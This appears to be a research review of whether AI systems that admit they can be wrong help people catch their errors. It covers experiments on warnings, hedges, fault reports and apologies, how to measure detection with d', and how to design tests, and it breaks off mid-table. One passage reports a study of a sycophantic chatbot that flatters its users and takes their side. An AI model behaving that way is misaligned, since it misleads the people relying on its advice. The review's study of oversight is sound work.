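# Whether AI systems that admit they can be wrong help or hinder human oversight of their errors

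## Human oversight of AI errors and four ways an AI can admit fallibility

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its output, correct its errors and report them to someone who can act. Hospitals, schools and software teams rely on this oversight as the safeguard that remains when the system goes wrong. Many AI systems now carry or produce statements that they may be, or have been, mistaken. Experiments can test whether such statements make the people who check the output (the overseers) better or worse at the job, and the answer matters to anyone who has to write the statements.

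A general practice in London used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that drafts summaries of incoming medical documents for a human reviewer to approve. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports the case of one of its patients, a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary recorded chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". According to the National Health Service's representative, a medical summariser spotted the mistake and started on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. The patient then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. A nurse who saw him for a routine blood test doubted the diagnosis, and together they found the AI summaries in his notes.

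### The steps of oversight

The summariser did the difficult part but then saved the wrong file. Oversight takes at least four steps and can fail at any of them. The overseer has to notice that something deserves a second look; check whether it is wrong, by going back to the source or running the code; correct it, which includes making sure that people use the corrected version; and report it. Saving the right file would have protected this patient, but protecting later patients would have required a report to Anima Health or to whoever approved the tool.

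Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the work in a similar way in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Interventions include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system. They separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist fixing one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch many cases and redesign what keeps failing. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes overwriting a bad output from calling in the developers who can adapt the system. A correction that nobody reports fixes only that output. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

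The errors are hard to notice because they read fluently. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* recounts a warning from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, about tools that transcribe medical consultations. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The tool dropped the word "null", leaving a note that looked normal but gave the patient a diagnosis the test had ruled out.

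Overseers can check an AI's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the available tests fail, and sometimes had a defect that the tests did not catch. Participants readily identified the defects that made tests fail. When the tests missed a defect, participants often ran generic checks that could not have exposed it or misread the evidence they had, and many remained highly confident. In interviews before the experiment, one user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Such users scrutinise an output once something has visibly gone wrong, and an admission of fallibility could in principle prompt them to scrutinise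 it earlier.

But an admission that helps at one step may do harm at another. If Annie had marked a single drug dose as doubtful, the reviewer might have checked the dose and missed the invented diabetes two lines above it. If an AI assistant apologises for an error and immediately gives the right answer, the user can correct the error easily but may see no further reason to tell anyone about it. An overall verdict that admissions "work" could hide such harms.

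### Kinds of admission

An admission of fallibility is any statement, by an AI system or on its behalf, that the system may be wrong or has been wrong. Designers mostly use four kinds, which differ mainly in when they appear and how precisely they point to an error.

A *general warning* is a notice that stays the same for every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In a table of earlier experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that researchers have tested this warning on medical students working through diagnoses. Because the notice never changes, it can't help readers tell which answers are wrong. At best, it makes them more careful overall.

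A *hedge* attaches doubt to a particular answer or part of one, in words, numbers or highlighting. The words may be in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("it is unclear whether..."). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recommends narrow hedges, such as a flag on one line of code or one date, partly because constant hedging annoys users and can look like incompetence. A hedge is useful only if it marks what is more likely to be wrong. The usual standard is *calibration*, which means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are correct. Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, also applies the term to people. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews that research, describes trust as calibrated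 when it matches the actual reliability of the aid. Even if a system's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, its users may trust it far too much or too little.

A *fault report* is a system's statement that it made a specific error or broke a specific instruction. For example, a coding agent might finish a task and report that it skipped a test it was told to run. This is the most informative kind of admission because it locates the fault and can do so before anyone has looked for it.

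In an *apology or concession*, the system expresses regret or agrees with an objection after someone has noticed the error. This comes too late to affect whether that person notices the error, but it may affect the later steps of oversight and how closely they check the next answer. The system may also concede mistakenly when a user objects to a correct answer.

### Two opposed predictions

Research on human teams gives some reason to expect that AI systems that admit error will help oversight. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members will not be punished for admitting errors, asking questions or objecting. When a senior colleague says "I got that wrong", others learn that mistakes are a normal subject of conversation and that they can raise one with little risk. If AI admissions have the same effect, people working with a system that admits error will more readily scrutinize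 its output and discuss its mistakes, and perhaps their own.

Reasoning about human colleagues does not automatically apply to AI systems. A surgeon who admits a mistake gives up some standing, and junior staff can infer how the surgeon will react to their own mistakes. An AI system cannot punish a nurse who objects to its summary. If the nurse fears anyone, it is the manager who bought the system or the doctor who signed the note, and the software's admission may not change how either reacts. An admission is most likely to encourage people to speak up where it gives them a pretext ("it did say it wasn't certain"), and least likely where the risk of speaking comes entirely from other people.

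Automation research, which began with autopilots and industrial control rooms, suggests the opposite. It distinguishes two basic errors: *over-reliance*, accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance*, rejecting one that is right. Definitions vary, however. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of human teams answering questions with AI help, counted over-reliance only when people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Teams did this in 1.7% of cases and failed to take correct advice in 3.9%. Over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed with one another on a wrong answer.

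*Automation complacency* underlies over-reliance. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which attributes complacency to attention, in that people watch a channel less closely when a machine is handling it. The related *automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

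An admission could lead to over-reliance in two ways. The first is that a system that admits mistakes seems candid, and people believe candid sources more. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) offers some support. In an experiment with 120 people, a social chatbot made an error, and then the chatbot itself, a web page or a second, expert chatbot corrected it. All three corrected the participants' beliefs equally well, but participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself than when another source did. The experiment measured credibility and did not test whether participants would catch the chatbot's next error. The extra trust is deserved if chatbots that correct themselves really are more reliable, but it becomes over-reliance if they only sound candid.

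The second route is delegation. Once a system flags some of its doubts, overseers start to treat unflagged output as cleared and rely on the flags instead of checking for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which well-designed alerts significantly improved the detection of hazards, but adds that poor ones can lead to complacency or alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms that sound too often.

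*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on financial advice that compared a system that advised on every decision with one that sometimes declined to advise and told users it was selective. People who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of the selective system's advice, while people who rated it low tended to accept less. The system abstained at random, so its selectivity was no evidence that the advice it did give was better. All the advice was sound, so the extra acceptance was harmless here and cannot count as over-reliance. The effect also does not clearly support the honesty route, since Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to relief from the effort of weighing so much advice. Still, the way the system gave advice affected how much of it people accepted, even though the quality of the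 advice stayed the same.

The two predictions could both be partly right, since a hedge might raise scrutiny of the sentence it marks and lower scrutiny of every other sentence. A fall in overall acceptance does not show that oversight has improved. People who have grown suspicious of everything also reject more wrong answers, so the relevant measure is whether they reject wrong answers more readily than correct ones.

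### How well people oversee an AI that admits nothing

People oversee AI less closely than the phrase "a human will check it" suggests, and any effect of an AI admitting fallibility starts from that baseline. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this oversight on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and told the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one, which was 3 points for a teacher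 who left the 5 unchanged.

| Version | Average error left, colleague label | Average error left, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 larger under AI label (p = 0.003) |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | 0.11 smaller under AI label (p = 0.69) |

For harsh grades, the difference between the labels, adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, is 22% of the error left under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by about 14%. For lenient grades there was no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the harsh one in either direction. Under both labels, teachers ended further from the fair grade in the lenient version than in the harsh one. They also had the answer key in front of them, which few overseers have. The design isolates deference to a label very cleanly, but it does so by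 leaving out the ambiguity and time pressure of real grading.

The teachers deferred to the AI grader even though they rated it well below the human one, and at the end of the survey their average willingness to let AI grade at all was slightly negative. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers deferred because strictness looks like competence, and in their statistical analysis they attribute most of the harsh-grade effect to the AI's perceived ability. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the teachers rated the AI's ability below the human grader's in the harsh version too, and they gave those ratings only after they had graded.

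Many admissions of fallibility seem meant to work by lowering the user's opinion of the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes a similar requirement in the EU's AI Act, that providers of high-risk systems enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI output. This requirement will not apply before December 2027. The Greek teachers already had a low opinion of the AI, but this did not protect the students whose work it undermarked. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou concludes that it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". That may well be true, but the experiment did not test it, because the AI grader never admitted it could be wrong and no group of teachers received a warning.

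Learning the right answer did change people's behaviour in another set of experiments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants argued for the correct answer in the early conversations, while others always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Most overseers don't have the correct answers to check against, and a doctor or a financial adviser may wait months to learn whether a piece of advice was good. An accurate fault report would give overseers such feedback, but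 a general warning would not, because it is the same whether the AI's answer is right or wrong.

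## How to measure whether people catch more errors

When an AI system admits it can be wrong, researchers often judge the effect by easy measures, such as how much people trust the system or how often they agree with it. Both can fall without people catching more errors.

### Why trust and agreement are poor measures

Oversight consists of what people do, so measuring their trust in an AI system is not enough. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so their reliance does not closely follow their trust. The Greek teachers, for instance, distrusted the AI grader but still deferred to its harsh grades.

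Measuring people's willingness to use a system has a similar weakness. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If a warning also lowered bids, that would show that people had become less keen on the tool, but not that they could spot its bad diagrams.

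Agreement is closer to behaviour, but someone who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore ask for a first answer and count how often people switch to the AI's. A low count may be good or bad, depending on whether the AI was right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted their first judgment, but they also kept it 66% of the time when the AI contradicted them and was right, so the 80% may not show vigilance. The AI was right in most of these disagreements, and following it every time would have produced more correct answers than people's own choices did.

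### Two acceptance rates and d′

A test therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs that people accept and the share of right outputs that they accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), for instance, reports both for every version of a puzzle task. Measuring only the first can make a useless intervention look effective. This happened with Bad News, an online game that teaches players to recognise misinformation. In its first evaluation, the more than 14,000 participants rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a later reanalysis of the game's trials that also took account of true headlines. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of news in general and no better at telling true from false.

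Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates those two changes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. Its measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose each output gives the overseer some impression of soundness. Right outputs tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but both vary, so their bell curves overlap. The overseer accepts every output whose impression is above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. It is 0 for someone who accepts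 right and wrong outputs equally often, and it grows as people get better at telling them apart.

Moving the line changes both acceptance rates but not d′. The line's position is called the *criterion*. It equals −½[z(right) + z(wrong)], which is negative for people inclined to accept and positive for people inclined to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether a judge has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more suspicious.

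The measures can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, people review 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, first without hedges and then with a hedge on every answer.

| | No hedges | Hedge on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) |
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 54 (67.5%) |
| z for right outputs | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| z for wrong outputs | 0.25 | −0.13 |
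| d′ | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 12 of 84 (14%) | 9 of 63 (14%) |

With hedges, people accept three fewer wrong outputs but also reject 18 more right ones, and the fall in d′ means that they tell right from wrong less well than before. The last row supports the same conclusion without assuming bell curves, since one accepted output in seven is wrong with or without hedges. An overseer who ignored the hedges and rejected a random quarter of the outputs they would have accepted would, on average, also end up with 9 wrong and 54 right. If hedges instead cut acceptance of wrong outputs to 45% and left acceptance of right ones at 90%, d′ would rise to about 1.41.

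Plain accuracy is a weaker measure because someone who accepted all 100 outputs unread would score 80, the same as people who judge the outputs without hedges. Accuracy does fall in this example, to 65, when hedges are added.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a change in real data that accuracy did not reveal. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy or d′, but people who received them needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people without AI. The shift was largest in the group whose recommendations came with explanations and uncertainty cues, although such cues might be expected to make people more cautious. The explanations may have caused the larger shift, since no group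 saw the cues without them. Also, d′ in this experiment measures how well people judged the word sets, and is a poor measure of how well they judged the AI's advice.

### When extra suspicion is worth its cost

A hospital might accept 18 needless rejections to stop three wrong diagnoses. Whether it should depends on how much harm a missed error does and how long the extra work takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a break-even figure, which is the extra minutes a way of working takes divided by the number of errors it prevents. The slower way is worthwhile if preventing one error is worth more than that many minutes.

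Suppose staff redo each rejected output by hand in 10 minutes, and the hedges make them spend 30 seconds longer checking every output. In the example they reject 37 outputs with hedges and 16 without, which adds 210 minutes of redoing, and the longer checks add 50. The hedges therefore take 260 extra minutes to prevent three errors, so they save time overall only if each of those errors would have taken up more than about 87 minutes on average. A false diabetes diagnosis could easily take up more than that in letters, appointments and corrections to the record, but a clumsy sentence in a draft email would not.

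However, the more harm an error does, the stronger the case also becomes for doing without the AI. If staff also redid the 84 outputs they accept when there are no hedges, and did so correctly, they would prevent all 12 remaining errors for 840 extra minutes, or 70 minutes per error. On these figures, hedging every answer is never the best choice. Leaving out the hedge is better when the harm from an error is equivalent to less than 70 minutes of staff time, and working by hand is better when it is more. The hedges make sense only where the harm is equivalent to more than 87 minutes and there are too few staff to do everything by hand. Even there, redoing a random quarter of the accepted outputs would prevent as many errors in less time.

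Suspicion does less harm in Lijo's own model, because a suspicious worker there checks for longer. Suppose an AI is fairly error-prone, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, and missing one loses 600 minutes. A worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes once missed errors are counted. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable loses only 7 minutes. On those numbers, a warning that makes people too suspicious does less harm than saying nothing and leaving them too trusting. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. When told that the drafts contained ten times fewer errors than they did, a reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

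The argument holds for people only if suspicion makes them check more carefully and they find errors as a result. In the 100-output example, suspicion mostly makes them discard good work. Any test should therefore separately record how long people spend checking outputs and how often they reject them.

### A benefit that probably came from deferring to the AI

*Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In an influential experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while talking to a language model, and the pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suspect that people used a simpler strategy, answering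 the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

Someone who knows 30% of the answers and defers to a model on the rest scores 79% if the model gets 70% of those right. That may be higher than either would score alone, but the person has caught no errors on questions they could not have answered themselves. The advantage over the model disappears if the model also gets right every question the person can answer.

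The evidence for this reading is the length of the conversations. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. If cross-examination had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations should have helped. The pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model. It did not appear for questions about long stories, which people could not answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full. This evidence is indirect because a hard question may both prolong a conversation and produce a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy likely contributed.

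They then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language) that few participants could answer alone. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-choice questions with a model that was right on three of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Participants who had not read them scored 69%, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Those who had read them scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

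A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. Scoring only those questions would have made the method look successful. But these readers moved less towards the model's answer in general, and there was no significant evidence that they had become better at telling when it was right. The probabilities they gave for their answers were also less accurate. The experiment cannot rule out a small improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones, but its results look much like those of the hedge on every answer.

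The second experiment gave people far better conditions for checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, saw GPT-4's answer to each and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look into. People with the suggestions got 73% right and people without them 74%, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. The research helped somewhat, since participants moved more strongly towards the AI's answer when it was right, but they also became more confident in its wrong answers. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as proof that the AI was right.

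Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so better suggestions might have helped more. Every participant was warned that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", so the experiment cannot show whether the warning helped.

### Designing a test

The EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check for it. One is a checklist, which an auditor might use to ask whether the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust" AI outputs. An employer could answer by pointing to a warning banner, but this would establish only that the system's admission that it can be wrong is on the screen. The other is to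 observe overseers at work and record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them. This takes time and expertise, and the employer may have to repeat it when the system or the staff change.

To test an admission, researchers should randomly assign overseers to three groups. One reviews the AI's outputs with the admission, another reviews the same outputs without it, and the third does the task without AI. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the admission. The third group shows whether people do better with the AI than without it. Benk and Miller needed such a group to discover that recommendations had shifted people's criterion. Without adding a group, researchers can and should also calculate the score a person would get by accepting every output, which Recchia and colleagues' participants failed to beat.

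Researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, either because they planted the errors or because experts have confirmed them. They also need to score long outputs piece by piece, because people may rely on one part of a text and reject another, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe. For example, if a medical summary contains a correct drug dose and an invented diagnosis, the reader should accept the dose and reject the diagnosis.

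Researchers should also vary the errors. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the questions differed far more than the participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the same scale), so a result based on the same few errors for everyone may mostly reflect those particular errors. Researchers should also rotate which outputs appear early and which appear late. One trial of the game Bad News with 1,002 people in India seemed to show better discrimination after playing, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the two sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no improvement.

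How often the AI errs in the test matters as much as which errors it makes, because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers added known breast cancers to a practice's ordinary screening work, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed more cancers during this work than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people searching for targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

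People miss a larger share of an AI's errors when the AI is more accurate. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found this when participants checked boxes that a mock image-recognition model had drawn around objects it had supposedly detected. A test in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore make overseers look more vigilant than they are at work, where errors are usually rarer. Planting errors in realistic tasks gives a baseline for how many people catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Researchers who plant errors in live work need to remove them before they can do harm.

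Besides what people accepted and rejected, the test should log whether they opened the source or ran the code, what they changed, which version they saved and whether they told anyone. Lijo recommends that an auditor inspect the finished work from every group without knowing which group produced it. A log of rejections would count the summariser who caught Annie's false diagnoses as a success, but the auditor would record a failure because the summariser then saved the original file. Researchers should also match incident reports to the planted errors, because the number of reports rises both when there are more errors and when people are more willing to report them.

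Participants who lose nothing by missing an error have little reason to look for one, so their pay should depend on the errors they miss.

Finally, the test has to last long enough for the admission to become familiar. Benk and Miller's participants judged only 20 puzzles, yet those who received plain or explained recommendations had lowered their criterion by the second ten. Familiarity may not be the only cause, since participants received feedback on only the first ten puzzles. People may read a notice carefully at first and later stop noticing it, which only a comparison of early and late errors in each group would reveal.

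### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers expect an admission to cut acceptance of wrong outputs from 60% to 45%. By convention they allow a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the z values for the chosen risk and the chosen chance of detection.

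Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people accept nearly everything and others very little. If each person judges four wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.2, the test needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many judgments. That brings the total to 272 judgments per group, or 68 people. With ten wrong outputs each, the factor rises to 2.8, so the test still needs 48 people per group. If the test also matches the AI's real error rate, each person must review 20 outputs to see four wrong ones when the AI errs 20% of the time, and 400 when it errs 1% of the time.

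With 20 outputs each, the same 68 people would also each judge 16 right outputs, enough to detect a fall in acceptance of right outputs from 90% to about 82% if those judgments are equally correlated. Changes in d′ are harder to establish because it combines two uncertain rates, and detecting the fall from 1.03 to 0.58 would take roughly 95 people per group. Researchers should not calculate d′ separately for each person from only four errors, because someone who accepts all four has an acceptance rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. They can instead pool each group's judgments or use a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between questions, as Recchia and colleagues did.

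Detecting a small effect requires a far larger study. With four errors per person as before, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 610 people per group. An experiment with 50 people per group could therefore find no significant difference even if a warning prevented a worthwhile number of errors.

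## General warnings that an AI can make mistakes

The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easy to write, but it is the same beside every answer, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can raise d′, a measure of how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, only if it prompts them to look harder and a harder look reveals the error. It should therefore help most where anyone who looks can see the error, and least where the overseer has nothing to check the answer against.

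For most users, a notice that AI can make mistakes is at best a reminder of what they already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which about 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% said that it never does.

### Warnings before a task people can do alone

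Three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain tested such a reminder under conditions that gave it a good chance of working. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. After some practice, participants classified 60 samples, each shown with a recommendation from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on the other ten, all of which had a narrow 60-to-40 majority of one particular colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its mistake as a habit.

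In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, tested a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The warning appeared on a separate screen before the task. The third experiment also included a group who read the warning but worked without AI.

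| Experiment and group | People | Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | Errors on similar samples with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy information | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
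| 3: general warning, no AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment the warning clearly helped (p = 0.005), although it explained only about 4% of the variation in errors that the other factors did not explain. Both groups made errors 6% of the time on equally close samples that the AI had classified correctly, so the warning did more than make people suspicious. Pooling each group's answers on the close samples gives a d′ of about 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it, which means warned people were somewhat better at telling the AI's wrong recommendations from its right ones.

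The same warning made no significant difference in the third experiment while the AI was on, but that experiment was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the second. When the two results are combined, the warning reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed by about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 16.

People working without the AI misclassified about 3% of the 60 samples, compared with about 6% for people who had it, whether or not they were warned. The AI reduced errors from 13% to between 3% and 5% on close samples that it classified correctly, but this benefit was smaller than the harm it did on samples it got wrong. The comparison is unfavorable to AI, since few employers would buy a system that is right 83% of the time for a task that people get 97% right unaided. But it shows that people who are warned can do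 better than people who aren't and still do worse than people without the AI.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment protected people from carrying the AI's bias into their own later decisions. Once the AI was off, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment supports the conclusion only weakly, and the second experiment supports it better.

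Conditions in all three experiments favored the warning. The evidence was on the screen, participants could judge it without help, and they had read the warning only minutes before. By contrast, a doctor who approves an AI's summary of a letter has to open the letter to find the error, and may have seen the warning many times.

### The notice that ChatGPT carries

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's actual notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After a student chose one, they presented feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

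This is good evidence against a large effect on these students, but not against a moderate one. The odds of changing a diagnosis were 1.09 times as high with the notice, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. The researchers made every case ambiguous on purpose, so switching was not clearly an error, and the trial measured persuasion rather than whether students caught mistakes. The students also gave the advice little weight, about half the average in earlier research on advice, and Kıyak and colleagues suspect that it had too little credibility for a warning to reduce it much. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, against 51% of the others (p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the notice led some students to explain their disagreement without changing what they decided.

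The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* finds that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects. It distinguishes a warning's effects on whether people doubt an answer, check it, and rely on it. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. When a warning fails in a study that examines only reliance, it is unclear whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but did not check, or checked and found nothing.

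### What readers think of the AI and which errors they catch

Some research on disclaimers measures only what readers think of a text. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with scientific information written by AI. The type of disclaimer generally did not change how readers judged the text. In the third experiment, a basic disclaimer made no difference compared with none, but longer disclaimers about either AI's strengths or its limitations raised credibility. The result for limitations fits the idea that people believe candid sources more.

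These experiments do not settle whether disclaimers help people catch errors, since people's opinions of an AI are a poor guide to how they use it. In tests, some warnings have changed opinions but not use, and others have done the reverse. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users and takes their side. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but its advice left them about as convinced that they were in the right as it did without labels. The differences were less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and none was significant.

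In the second Deusto experiment, warned people followed fewer wrong recommendations, but their estimate of how often the AI erred (24%) was not significantly higher than unwarned people's (21%). In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but followed wrong recommendations most often. A designer who judges a warning by whether it lowers users' opinion of the AI could therefore drop an effective warning or keep an ineffective one.

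### Stating how often the AI is wrong

The warning that an AI "can make mistakes" is true of a system that errs once in a thousand answers and of one that errs in most of them. Overseers can tell the two apart if they have a measured error rate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do with that information. Its 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each participant guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and half the participants learned how many.

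| AI's accuracy | Disclosed? | Switched to the AI's guess | Change from own accuracy, in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
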